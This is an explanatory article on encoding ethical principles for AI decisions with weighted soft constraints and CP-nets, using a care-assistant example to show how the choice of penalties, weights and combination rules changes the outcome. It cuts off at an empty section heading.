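# Weighted constraints and CP-nets for ethical decisions by AI systems

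## What does a constraint or preference engine for ethics do?

An ethical constraint or preference engine is a program that takes ethical principles written in a formal notation, along with a set of possible decisions, and returns the decision that best fits the principles. Artificial intelligence researchers who study constraints and preferences developed these notations for ordinary problems such as scheduling and product choice. Since about 2016, a few groups have tried them on ethics, mostly in small prototypes. This work is part of machine ethics, which studies how to build moral principles into automated decisions. It takes a top-down approach, in which people write the principles out as explicit rules or rankings, whereas a bottom-up approach trains a system on examples of right and wrong conduct.

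### Features and outcomes

Suppose a software care assistant detects that a patient at home has skipped a dose of medicine. It must decide whether to ask for the patient's consent before telling anyone, whether to share the medication record with the clinic, and whether to name the patient on that record or use only a case number. Each of these is a *feature*, an aspect of the decision that can take different values. An *outcome* is a complete choice, with one value for every feature, such as "ask for consent, share the record, and use only a case number."

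Three features with two values each give eight outcomes, which a person could rank by hand. In general, n two-valued features give 2^n outcomes, so ten features give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues therefore consider it usually infeasible to ask someone to rank all the outcomes directly (*CP-nets*, a 2004 journal article posted online in 2011).

A compact encoding states preferences about a few features at a time, and a program can work out from these how whole outcomes compare. If the ranking of each feature's values depends on at most two other features, twenty two-valued features need at most 20 × 4 = 80 lines of preference table, whereas a full ranking would have to cover about a million outcomes. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, expect ethics to need compact encodings too. People effortlessly ignore irrelevant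 detail when they make a moral decision, but a program has to work from an explicit description of every feature.

### Hard and soft constraints

A *hard constraint* is a condition that every acceptable outcome must meet. In this example, the care assistant has two. The first, which is logical rather than ethical, is that the patient's name can go only on a record that the assistant shares. The second is that the assistant must never share a record under the patient's name without asking first. Together, they rule out three of the eight outcomes.

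| Ask consent? | Share record? | Name patient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | stays |
| yes | yes | no | stays |
| yes | no | yes | removed: no record to put a name on |
| yes | no | no | stays |
| no | yes | yes | removed: named record without consent |
| no | yes | no | stays |
| no | no | yes | removed: no record to put a name on |
| no | no | no | stays |

Hard constraints cannot distinguish between the five remaining outcomes, since all five satisfy them. To do that, an engine needs *soft constraints*, conditions that an outcome may break, each with a grade, penalty or rank that records how badly. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) point out in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* that a hard constraint is just a soft constraint with two grades, satisfied and violated.

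Two soft encodings matter most for ethics. Violating a *weighted constraint* adds a numerical penalty, and the best outcome has the lowest total penalty. A *CP-net* (conditional preference network) is a graph of features, each with a table that ranks that feature's values given the values of its parent features, without using numerical weights.

Grades are easy to get wrong. Loreggia and colleagues illustrate soft constraints with two activities, A and B, at times a and b. A must not come after B, and the closer together they are, the better. The paper gives each permitted pair of times the grade (b − a)/b, where a higher grade means a better schedule. But this formula gives higher grades to activities that are further apart. If B is at time 10, A gets a grade of 0.9 at time 1 and only 0.1 at time 9. The ratio a/b would match the description. The mistake is harmless in a toy schedule, but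 an engine would run on reversed grades or a reversed ethical penalty without any error message.

### Better, equal and incomparable

In a *total order*, one of any two different outcomes is better than the other. Many engines also allow ties. In a *partial order*, some pairs of outcomes have no ranking at all, and these outcomes are called *incomparable*.

The care assistant runs into incomparability quickly. Say its designers hold three principles, each with the rider "all else being equal": asking is better than not asking, sharing is better than withholding (a missed dose can be dangerous), and leaving the patient unnamed is better than naming. One of the five surviving outcomes satisfies all three, namely to ask, share and leave the patient unnamed. Now suppose that the clinic's consent form carries the patient's name, so that the assistant cannot both obtain consent for sharing and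 keep the patient unnamed. The ideal outcome is gone. Neither asking nor sharing is plainly worse than asking and then withholding the record, so that outcome drops out as well. Three remain:

- ask, and share the record under the patient's name;
- ask, and withhold the record;
- share the record under a case number, without asking.

Each option breaks exactly one principle, and the designers never ranked the breaches. Boutilier and colleagues describe the same gap in abstract form. Suppose someone prefers a₁ to a₂ and b₁ to b₂, all else being equal. The combination a₁b₁ is then best and a₂b₂ worst, but if a₁b₁ is impossible, the two preferences don't determine whether a₁b₂ or a₂b₁ is next best, because "all else being equal" preferences don't specify trade-offs.

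It is a mistake to treat incomparable outcomes as equals. Indifference is a judgement that two outcomes are equally good, so any improvement to one makes it the better of the two. When outcomes are incomparable, nobody has made a judgement, and a small improvement does not supply one. For example, sharing the unnamed record and telling the patient afterwards is presumably better than sharing it silently. If the designers had declared silent sharing exactly as good as asking and withholding, telling the patient afterwards would make sharing the better option. If they had left the two incomparable, telling the patient would not settle which is better. Tossing a coin is harmless when outcomes are equal, but when they are incomparable it may select one that the designers would have rejected had they thought about the pair.

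Weighted constraints can always compare two options, because each option's total is a number. CP-nets often can't, because a CP-net without cycles generally produces only a partial ordering, as *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) notes. But weighted constraints require somebody to supply the numbers. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this trade-off with wine. Saying "I prefer red to white" is more natural than giving red 0.7 and white 0.4. The statement carries less information than the numbers, but nobody has to choose values carefully to keep them consistent.

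### From a situation to a decision

A full constraint or preference engine describes the situation, encodes the principles, removes the forbidden outcomes, ranks the rest, returns the best one, and reports why it chose that outcome.

The formalisms help least with the first step, in which someone or something has to turn the world into features that the engine can use. Greene and colleagues pointed out that even a rule as simple as "don't lie" contains no description of machine movements, so the machine has to recognise which acts of communication would count as lying in a given context. In 2016, they suspected that doing this in full would take something like general intelligence. In the care example, somebody did the hard part before the eight-row table was drawn up, by deciding that consent, sharing and naming are the features that matter and that the patient's reason for skipping the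 dose is not one of them.

The middle steps are the engine itself. Hosobe and Satoh work through an example in *A Soft Constraint-Based Framework for Ethical Reasoning*, a 2024 conference paper. A company that recommends jobs wants to send customer data to a remote processing site and get a result back. The decision has five features, each with two possible values: which dataset to use, for what purpose, by which route to send it, by which route to return the result, and which process to run. There are therefore 32 possible outcomes. One hard constraint encodes a legal rule that the company may use the second dataset only for analysis. Another fixes the purpose as recommendation. Together they require the company to use the first dataset and leave eight outcomes.

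Six norms then rank the eight outcomes. Four concern privacy, one concerns bias in the algorithm, and one concerns the efficiency of the transfer, which is hardly an ethical norm. When Hosobe and Satoh treat all six as equally important, the single best outcome is to route the data through the node inside the European Union both ways and run the less biased process. It ranks first under five norms, tied under some of them, and last under the efficiency norm. The final step, the report, could contain roughly this kind of list. The problem is artificial, and Hosobe and Satoh solved it by hand.

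An engine finds the best outcome or decides which of two given outcomes is better. It does not write out the whole ranking, which would be hopeless with a million outcomes. The difficulty of each task depends on the encoding. With soft constraints, as Domshlak and colleagues set out, finding the best outcome is NP-complete, meaning roughly that no known method stays fast on every large problem. Comparing two outcomes is easy, because the engine only has to combine the grades of each and compare the results. For CP-nets without cycles, a program can find the best outcome in time proportional to the size of the network, provided that no hard constraints interfere, but deciding which of two outcomes is better is NP-hard. An assistant that faces two bad options and little time needs that comparison, and Loreggia and colleagues name its difficulty as a possible obstacle to using CP-nets in ethics.

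Some designs run the steps repeatedly. *Realtime Compliance Mechanism for AI (RECOMP)* (Paschke, Satoh and Ganascia, 2024) describes one such design, from a French, German and Japanese project on legal and ethical compliance. A planner generates physically possible plans, and a legal checker discards every plan that contains an illegal action. A selector then picks the ethically best of the legal plans, and another module carries out that plan's first action. The cycle then starts again, because the environment may have changed. The care assistant, for example, would decide again if the patient took the medicine while the assistant was still waiting for an answer about consent.

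### Preferences and ethical priorities

The rankings so far have been ethical ones. A care assistant also serves a person with likes and dislikes, who may want as few questions as possible, or may want the clinic to hear nothing at all. Rossi and Mattei separate these *preferences* from *ethical priorities*, which may override them. Their examples are everyday ones. A driver would like to get home as fast as possible, and the law sets a speed limit. Someone likes certain foods, and a doctor has prescribed a diet. (The diet shows that "ethical" covers a lot of ground here, including any outside guideline that takes precedence over taste.)

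Preferences and ethical priorities rank the same outcomes, so one formalism can represent both. Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, advise keeping them separate rather than merging them into a single list of constraints. Designers can then decide how to combine the two, and different parties can supply them. For example, a patient can supply the preferences and a hospital or regulator the priorities. The simplest rule for combining them, given in Rossi's slides *Moral Preferences*, is to put the moral order first and follow the preferences only when they are consistent with it. Under that rule, the engine would disregard a patient's wish for secrecy wherever the moral order ranks sharing information above withholding it. The engine will apply whichever ranking it is given, so whoever writes the moral order has to decide whether this is right for a competent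 adult who chose to skip a pill.

### Origins

These methods were developed for purposes other than ethics. In 1992, Alan Borning and colleagues published constraint hierarchies, which sort soft constraints into levels of importance. General frameworks for soft constraints followed in the mid-1990s and CP-nets in 1999. Product configuration was a typical use. In the setting Domshlak and colleagues describe, the manufacturer has hard constraints on which components fit together and soft ones on supply time, while the customer has conditional preferences about the product. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, a 2022 preprint on moral judgement, also lists web service composition and other decision aids among the uses of CP-nets.

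Research on constraints and preferences turned to ethics with a project that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, helped to fund. According to Rossi's slides, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, the team included Francesca Rossi and Brent Venable, who work on constraints and preferences, the psychologist Joshua Greene, the philosopher John Tasioulas and the roboticist Brian Williams. Their 2016 paper proposes an approach to decisions by groups of people and machines, but reports no experiments. Rossi and Venable also worked with Andrea Loreggia and Nicholas Mattei on a method that compares a CP-net of preferences with one of ethical priorities. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) extended the approach to duties that arise only once someone has broken another duty.

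Ken Satoh, Hiroshi Hosobe, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and colleagues came to similar tools from legal reasoning. The 2024 paper by Hosobe and Satoh cites none of the Rossi group's work, so the two lines of research seem to have developed with little contact. They also differ on which constraints should be hard. Greene and colleagues wanted hard constraints for the basic ethical "laws" and softer, ranked constraints for the rest of common-sense morality. RECOMP reserves hard constraints for the law and treats all ethical norms as soft. The French funder ANR describes the same division in its summary, *Research on Real Time Compliance Mechanism for AI*. No ethical norm in RECOMP can therefore rule out a plan. If every legal plan is ethically bad, the selector still returns the least bad one, and the system acts on it.

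### Deployment

As of October 2026, no engine of this kind appears to be in deployed use. The most recent work in the CP-net line, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2025), studies how people judge queue-jumping and presents a model that predicts their judgements. RECOMP ran from 2020 to 2024, according to the German funder's record (DFG, *Research on Realtime Compliance Mechanism for AI*), and produced working software modules. The overview by Paschke and colleagues describes scenarios for these modules in data transfer, personal data wallets, chat moderation and access to medical records, but reports no users or measurements. Hosobe and Satoh list a solver for their framework and tests on more practical problems as future work.

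There is no public record of an engine that makes or recommends real decisions using explicit ethical principles. Soft constraints are ordinary industrial tools, though, so a company could be running a scheduler with a fairness penalty and never call it ethics. The lack of published deployments does not rule this out.

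## Can an ethical principle be expressed as a ranking of outcomes?

The case for encoding ethics in preference formalisms rests on a short argument, which Loreggia and colleagues put forward in 2017:

1. Ethical principles are priority orderings over the possible decisions.
2. Preferences are also orderings over the possible decisions.
3. Formalisms designed for preferences can therefore carry ethical principles.

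The 2017 paper concludes from the shared structure only that ethical requirements will need compact encodings. Rossi and Mattei drew the wider conclusion a year later, adding that the formalisms might need adapting. Both papers call their conclusions conjectures. Neither argues that ethical principles are orderings, which is the premise in doubt. If it is false, an engine can search its ranking without error and still make the wrong ethical decision.

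### Matching theories to formalisms

Loreggia and colleagues pair several kinds of ethical theory with the formalism that seems to suit each.

| Ethical theory | Formalism | How it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology, which sorts acts into permissible, impermissible and obligatory | Hard constraints | A permissible act is one of several solutions, an impermissible act is not a solution, and an obligatory act is the only solution |
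| Utilitarianism | Weighted constraints | Maximising utility becomes minimising total cost |
| Judging an option by its worst violation | Fuzzy constraints | The lowest grade on any constraint is the grade of the whole outcome |
| Theories that order acts without measuring them | CP-nets | Tables rank values without numbers |

The definition of "obligatory" in the table's deontological row needs to change, because it applies to complete outcomes, whereas most duties concern a single feature. If a regulator adds a third hard constraint to the care assistant, that it must always ask for consent, three outcomes remain as solutions, and the assistant asks in all of them. Asking is plainly obligatory, but under the table's definition nothing is obligatory unless there is only one solution. It would work better to call a feature's value obligatory when every solution contains it.

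Loreggia and colleagues raise a larger problem themselves when they concede that Kant's criteria for sorting acts are "far from being defined as forbidden simultaneous assignments" to a set of variables. Kant's best-known test is whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that applying this kind of test requires simulating what would happen if everyone did the act. A list of forbidden combinations does not include such a simulation.

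Loreggia and colleagues suggest writing a separate set of hard constraints for each domain. In practice, people would run Kant's test and the engine would store their answers. This works only for cases that someone has tested. A constraint against sharing a named record without consent still applies when the patient is unconscious, whereas a Kantian would run the test again.

### Verdicts that depend on the alternatives

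Philosophers have a precise version of the question whether a moral theory is a ranking. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, write [K] for the options available in a situation K, and R(K) for the options that a theory permits there. A ranking ≽ represents the theory if, in every situation,

R(K) = {x in [K] : x ≽ y for every y in [K]}.

A ranking expresses an ethical principle if the permitted options are always exactly those that rank at least as high as every other available option. Some reasonable theories fail this condition. Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which politeness forbids a dinner guest to take the biggest piece of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, the medium piece is the biggest, so the guest may take only the small one.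 No ranking can give both verdicts, because the first requires the medium piece to rank at least as high as the small one, and the second requires it to rank lower.

Hard constraints have the same problem, since a fixed list of acceptable outcomes either includes the medium piece or doesn't, whatever other pieces are available. The problem also arises outside manners. If an assistant must not recommend the most expensive treatment on offer, whether it may recommend a given treatment depends on what the others cost.

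The obvious fix is to add the feature "is the biggest piece on offer." Taking the medium piece when it is the biggest and taking it when it is the middle one are then different outcomes, and a ranking can separate them. But Dietrich and List warn that if designers write the whole situation into the description of each option, no option ever occurs in two situations, and a ranking can reproduce any set of verdicts. The claim that ethics is a ranking is then trivially true, and a table built this way gives no guidance on a new situation.

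One extra feature is far from that extreme, though, and Dietrich and List's own proposal gives the engine designers some support. They represent a moral theory by specifying which properties matter in each context and how those properties weigh against each other, which is much like choosing features and then writing constraints over them. So the engines may be easier to defend than the argument made for them, provided that the features can describe both the situation and the option.

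### Promises, motives and who acts

Many duties depend on something other than an act's consequences. A promise binds because of what someone said earlier, and a gift given to humiliate is a different act from one given in kindness. Philosophers have worked for decades on rankings of outcomes that respect such duties, a project they call *consequentializing*. *Consequentializing moral theories* describes the method as taking whatever a theory treats as relevant to the rightness of acts and making it relevant to the ranking of outcomes. If breaking promises is wrong, then "a promise is broken" becomes a feature of the outcome and lowers its rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* reports that philosophers now standardly define an act's outcome as everything that would be true if the agent performed it, including motives and past events.

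Such features are not enough when it matters who does the wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. According to common sense, he should keep his promise, but a ranking that counts broken promises favors breaking it, because that results in one broken promise instead of two.

An engine with weighted constraints can also breach a duty to prevent more breaches by others. Suppose the care assistant can stop two nurses from each sharing a record without consent, but only by sharing one without consent itself. If every breach has a penalty of 1, sharing totals 1 and not sharing totals 2, so the engine shares. Designers can make the ranking relative to the agent by raising the penalty for the assistant's own breaches to 3. The assistant then won't share a record to stop two nurses, but it will to stop four. Enough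 breaches by other people will outweigh any finite penalty, so a duty that must never be overridden has to be a hard constraint.

Permissions need a different method. Someone with a severe headache and one aspirin may either take it or give it to a stranger with a mild headache. A single ranking by total relief forbids giving it away. The encyclopedia describes a theory with two rankings, one by overall good and one by the good of everyone except the agent, which forbids an act only if some alternative ranks higher on both. Taking the aspirin ranks higher on overall good and giving it away ranks higher on the good of others, so both are allowed. An engine that works with a partial order can easily apply this theory by returning every undominated outcome.

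Extra features can therefore express a good deal, but each new two-valued feature doubles the number of outcomes, and a program has to be able to establish the feature's value. A program can look up whether the assistant told the patient on Monday that it would keep the information private, but it can only guess whether a relative is asking out of concern.

A ranking may also misstate why an act is wrong. W. D. Ross and other philosophers thought that breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong, whereas under a ranking it is wrong because its outcome ranks low. According to *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, a decision model may give the right verdicts and still miss the motivation behind a theory. The best reply is that an engine is a tool. Some philosophers who consequentialize for practical purposes, such as Seth Lazar, want a theory's verdicts in a form they can calculate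 with, and don't claim that the ranking makes acts right. Engine designers can take the same position, as long as they don't present the ranking as the reason an act is right or wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether the recipe always reproduces even a theory's verdicts. *Consequentializing moral theories* claims that it works for any plausible theory. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) denies that it works for two major theories, Kantian ethics and Aristotle's virtue ethics.

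Moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong, are also difficult to express as a ranking. Hard constraints represent them easily, as a problem with no solution. A ranking of finitely many outcomes has at least one top outcome unless it is circular, and philosophers disagree about whether circular rankings are legitimate. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* offers at least five ways to construct a consequentialist theory that allows for dilemmas. Designers who believe in dilemmas should add a separate check for them to any engine that always returns the least bad outcome, as RECOMP's selector does.

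### Values with no common scale

Two values are *incommensurable* if no common scale measures both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can either stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may find the two options incomparable rather than equal.

Weighted constraints cannot leave two outcomes unranked, since their totals can always be compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name CP-nets among the formalisms that can. Soft constraints can too if their grades are only partly ordered. For example, an engine could give each outcome one grade for freedom and one for security, and rank one outcome above another only when it is at least as good on both and better on one. The objection therefore applies to adding up costs, but not to ranking outcomes in general.

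A partial order doesn't show why two outcomes are unranked. The designers may never have considered the pair, or they may have considered it carefully and concluded that no ranking exists. An engine reports both cases as incomparable, although asking the designers for a ranking makes sense only in the first. Observing people's choices is unlikely to separate the cases either. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behavioural data rarely distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty.

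Defenders of weights can reply that an assistant has to do something, and that a number at least lets others inspect the trade-off. This reply is fair for narrow tasks where the people affected accept the exchange rate, such as minutes of delay against the cost of a delivery. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves allow numerical rewards where people are willing to put their values on one scale. The reply is much weaker when consent is weighed against safety, because someone may have entered a number only because the system required one.

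### Choosing under risk

So far each option has led to one known outcome. Real options rarely do, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

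A cure is clearly better than relief, and relief is better than death, but this ranking doesn't tell Jill what to prescribe. The standard method is to give each outcome a number, its *utility*, and to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The encyclopedia sets a cure at 100, relief at 90 and death at −100. Drug A then scores 90, while B and C each score 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so Jill should prescribe A. If relief is set at −10 instead, the ranking is unchanged, but A scores −10, so by this method Jill should prescribe B or C, either of which has a 50% chance of killing John. The choice therefore depends on how far apart the utilities are, which a CP-net doesn't record.

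Weighted constraints contain numbers, but these may not be suitable. Designers who check only that the totals rank known outcomes correctly could accept either set of numbers for Jill's case. A hard constraint such as "never cause a death" may exclude every option if it rules out any chance of causing one. If it rules out only certain death, it allows a drug that kills half the time. Giving death an infinite penalty doesn't help, because even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite penalty is infinite, so the engine would score a tiny risk the same as a large one. *Duty and Doubt* observes that deontologists have not offered a systematic account of how to decide under doubt either.

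Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, propose adding probabilities to the encoding. Their framework has a list of circumstances c, such as a pedestrian in the road, and a list of ethical objectives e, such as minimising harm. An action a scores

U(a) = Σ P(c) × P(e|c) × u(a|c,e),

summed over all circumstances and objectives, and the system takes the action with the highest score. P(c) is the probability of a circumstance, P(e|c) is the priority of an objective in that circumstance, and u is the utility of the action for both together. The priorities add up to 1, so although the paper calls them probabilities, they behave like weights that change with the situation.

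The formula's general form is right, but Upreti and colleagues require the probabilities of the circumstances to add up to 1, which makes sense only if exactly one circumstance holds at a time. Their own medical examples include critical condition and a history of heart disease, and the same patient can easily have both. Assigning probabilities to complete situations instead would avoid the problem.

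They also want small changes in probability to produce only small changes in the decision. This is possible for a score but not for a choice between two actions. If a breach of consent has a penalty of 5 and harm from an untreated missed dose has a penalty of 100, the assistant should share the record once the chance of harm passes 5%, so it will withhold the record at 4.9% and share it at 5.1%.

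Upreti and colleagues illustrate the framework with a self-driving car that must minimise casualties first, then damage, then interference with its course. In one scenario, three pedestrians are on its default route and two are on the alternative. Under these priorities the car should switch, yet they treat the case as an open dilemma because switching means intervening against the two. The ranking therefore seems to leave out something they think matters. The framework is a proposal. They sketch its theorems rather than prove them, and they do not test a system.

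Expected utility is still the best available way to handle risk, and a designer can use it without accepting utilitarianism. According to the encyclopedia, a utility can represent the strength of the reasons to choose an outcome, including reasons about who acts. A designer who distrusts the numbers could instead give a CP-net a cruder feature, "risk to the patient", with the values low, medium and high.

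### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue against the idea that preferences adequately represent human values, which they call part of a *preferentist* approach to AI. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, collects evidence for this view. People often act against their stated attitudes and adapt what they want to what they can get. In two experiments Li cites, about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference do not allow. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods for training language models on preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

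Much of this criticism does not apply to the engines, because the critics mostly use "preference" to mean what people want, as inferred from their choices and ratings. Loreggia and colleagues need only a mathematical ordering, which a hospital ethics board can specify without consulting anyone's tastes. The criticism does apply when designers learn the ordering from people's choices.

One objection applies to ranking itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preference a *thin* concept because it records that one option is better but not why. Values such as honesty or helpfulness are *thick*, meaning that they both describe an act and judge it. Someone who knows why sharing a record was right, and not only that it ranked first, can work out what to do with a voicemail.

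Encoded principles contain somewhat more than a ranking, since each constraint concerns named features such as consent. But the engine doesn't use the meanings of those names. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that judging whether an act is helpful requires estimating what the other person is trying to do and whether the act advanced it. They model human decisions in three stages: evaluate the options under each value, combine the evaluations as far as they can be combined, then decide. A constraint engine or a CP-net could handle the last two stages. If it receives "helpful" as a feature already marked yes or no, the evaluation has happened elsewhere, and any error in it carries into the decision.

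## How do weighted constraints settle a conflict between principles?

An engine with weighted constraints settles a conflict between principles by adding up each option's penalties. Combining the penalties with a different rule can change the decision, even when everyone agrees how badly each option breaks each principle.

### The parts of a soft constraint problem

A soft constraint problem consists of features, the values they can take (their *domains*), constraints, and a *preference structure*. Each constraint covers one or more features and grades every combination of their values. For example, a constraint on consent and sharing can give a bad grade to sharing without consent and a good grade to the other three combinations.

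The preference structure, which specifies how the grades work, has five parts: (A, +, ×, 0, 1). A is the set of possible grades. The signs + and × stand for two operations that the designers choose, which need not be ordinary addition and multiplication. The operation + compares grades: b is at least as good as a exactly when a + b = b. The operation × combines the grades from all the constraints into one grade for the whole outcome. The symbols 0 and 1 stand for the worst and best grades. Loreggia and colleagues give these three instances:

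| Instance | Grades A | + (compare) | × (combine) | 0 (worst) | 1 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (hard constraints) | true, false | or | and | false | true |
| Fuzzy | numbers from 0 to 1 | take the higher | take the lower | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted | costs from 0 to infinity | take the lower | ordinary addition | infinity | 0 |

The weighted row is confusing at first, because its × is ordinary addition and its best grade, "1", is a cost of 0. *Semiring-Based CSPs and Valued CSPs* (Bistarelli, Montanari and colleagues, 1999) writes costs as negative numbers instead, so that higher is always better, but the decisions are the same.

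The operations must also give the same result whatever order an engine combines the grades in. Combining the worst grade with any other must give the worst grade, so a weighted problem can include a hard constraint by giving its violation an infinite penalty. Combining two grades must never produce a grade better than either one.

Loreggia and colleagues suggest that this last condition may be open to debate in ethics. It means that the formalism can represent only negative preferences, as Bistarelli and Rossi point out for preferences in general in *Semiring-based soft constraints*. A good deed therefore cannot offset a breach. Designers who want helping a patient to count have to penalize the failure to help, or use an extension that Bistarelli and Rossi describe, in which positive and negative grades can offset each other.

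### One set of costs, three decisions

Suppose a patient keeps missing doses and the care assistant has to inform the clinic. It can send the whole record, ask the patient each time before sending a short note, or send a weekly summary that the patient has agreed to in advance. The designers score each option on safety, privacy and burden on the patient, where 0 means no breach and higher numbers mean worse breaches.

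| Option | Safety | Privacy | Burden | Sum | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the whole record | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Ask repeatedly and send a short note | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Send an agreed weekly summary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The note has the lowest total penalty, and the summary has the smallest maximum penalty. If safety comes first and the other principles only break ties, as in a constraint hierarchy, the assistant sends the whole record. All three rules use the same table and none involves a mistake, so choosing between them is an ethical decision. Adding the penalties lets a gain on one principle offset a loss on another. Minimizing the largest penalty protects every principle from a severe breach. Putting safety first rules out accepting even a small loss of safety to prevent an invasion of privacy, however large.

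Designers could also keep a separate grade for each principle, as with freedom and security earlier. The three options are then incomparable, because in any pair each option is better than the other on some principle. In the version that Bistarelli, Montanari and colleagues define, the operation + returns the lowest cost in each column, (0, 1, 0), a combination that no option achieves.

Fuzzy constraints apply the worst-cost rule. If a cost c becomes the grade 1 − c/10, the lowest grades are 0.4 for the record, 0.7 for the note and 0.8 for the summary, so the rule selects the summary. Loreggia and colleagues recommend fuzzy constraints for safety-critical applications because they focus on the worst grade. Bistarelli, Montanari and colleagues compare adding costs to utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and the worst-cost rule to egalitarianism, which looks after whoever is worst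 off. The comparison is loose here because the columns in the table are principles rather than people. All the costs may fall on the same patient, in which case evening them out does not make the decision fairer to anyone.

Both rules require comparisons across principles, such as judging a privacy cost of 6 to be worse than a burden of 3. Adding costs also requires the sizes of the differences between them to be meaningful. If the designers replace every cost with its square root, the order of the individual costs stays the same, and the summary still has the smallest worst cost. But the sums become about 2.4 for the record, 3.7 for the note and 4.2 for the summary, so the record now has the lowest sum. Designers who can only rank breaches by severity therefore have no good reason to add the costs.

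### How much the weights matter

So far the three principles have had equal weight. If the designers multiply the safety costs by a weight w, the totals are:

- whole record: 6
- note: w + 4
- summary: 2w + 4

The note wins if w is below 2, ties with the record at 2, and loses to it above 2. The summary's penalty is always w higher than the note's, so the summary loses to the note whenever w is positive.

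The same calculation shows that the note still wins if only the privacy weight changes and stays above 0.8, or if only the burden weight changes and stays below 4/3. The designers could nearly double the weight of safety without affecting the decision, but cutting the weight of privacy by a little over a fifth would make the assistant send the whole record. The decision is just as sensitive to the scores. If the designers had given the record a privacy score of 5 instead of 6, it would have tied with the note.

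The weekly summary rarely wins on a weighted sum, even though it looks like an even compromise. It wins only if burden has more than half of the total weight and privacy more than a third, which leaves less than a sixth for safety. For example, with weights of 1 for safety, 4 for privacy and 6 for burden, the summary has the lowest total at 22, compared with 23 for the note and 24 for the record. Someone who prefers the summary because it does badly on no principle probably wants a different combination rule, and adjusting the weights is a poor way to get one.

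Designers should publish the ranges of weights over which a decision stays the same, as well as the weights they chose. The people affected may have no view on whether safety should have a weight of 1.4, but they can discuss whether it matters more than twice as much as privacy and burden.

Designers can also use the ranges to decide which numbers to ask for. Bistarelli and Rossi note that people may find it tedious to specify every grade, or may want to keep some private, and that an engine can sometimes find the best outcome with grades missing. For example, if nobody has scored the summary for safety, its total is at least 4. It can beat the note's total of 5 only if its safety cost is below 1, so the designers only need to decide whether it is.

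Probabilities can give weights a definite meaning. In a *probabilistic* constraint problem, each constraint has a probability p of belonging to the real problem, and the engine looks for the outcome most likely to satisfy every constraint that does belong. If the probabilities are independent, that likelihood is the product of (1 − p) over the constraints the outcome breaks. Bistarelli, Montanari and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a weighted problem in which each violation adds a penalty of −log(1 − p).

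In ethics, p could be the designers' confidence that a principle is valid. Breaking one principle that is 99% likely to be valid is then as bad as breaking two that are each 90% likely to be valid, because 0.01 = 0.1 × 0.1. But these weights ignore how serious a breach is, so a rule of etiquette that everyone accepts would outweigh a disputed rule against serious harm. Designers can also try to learn weights from people's moral judgements, though this raises other problems.

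A limit on the total can keep an engine from choosing a terrible option just because the others are worse. Schiex (2005), in *Soft constraint processing*, describes weighted problems with a ceiling k, in which a total of k or more is unacceptable. With equal weights and a ceiling of 6, the record and the summary are both unacceptable, and only the note remains. With a ceiling of 5, no option remains, and the engine can report this to a person instead of acting on the least bad one. A ceiling can also make many small breaches together as unacceptable as one forbidden act, which only some designers will want.

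### Imitating a strict priority

In this example, any safety weight above 2 selects the safest option, but the same weight may not do so for other sets of options. To imitate a strict priority for safety, the weight has to be large enough that the smallest safety breach outweighs any combination of lesser breaches. If all scores are whole numbers, and privacy and burden can each add at most 6 to the total penalty, a safety weight of 13 is enough because the lesser breaches add up to at most 12.

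Bistarelli, Montanari and colleagues give a general method for weighting constraints that an outcome either keeps or breaks. The designers sort the constraints into levels of importance and give each constraint on the lowest level a weight of 1. To get the next level's weight, they multiply the current level's weight by one more than the number of constraints on the current level. With four minor constraints, three serious ones and one grave one, the weights are 1, 5 and 20. Breaking every minor and serious constraint gives a total penalty of 4 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 19, which is less than the penalty of 20 for breaking the grave one.

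This imitation of a strict ranking can fail if someone later adds constraints without adjusting the weights. With two more minor constraints, the lesser breaches can add up to 21, and the engine may commit the grave breach to avoid them. The correct weights for the longer list are 1, 7 and 28. Constraint hierarchies avoid this problem because the designers state the levels directly.

### What the worst cost leaves out

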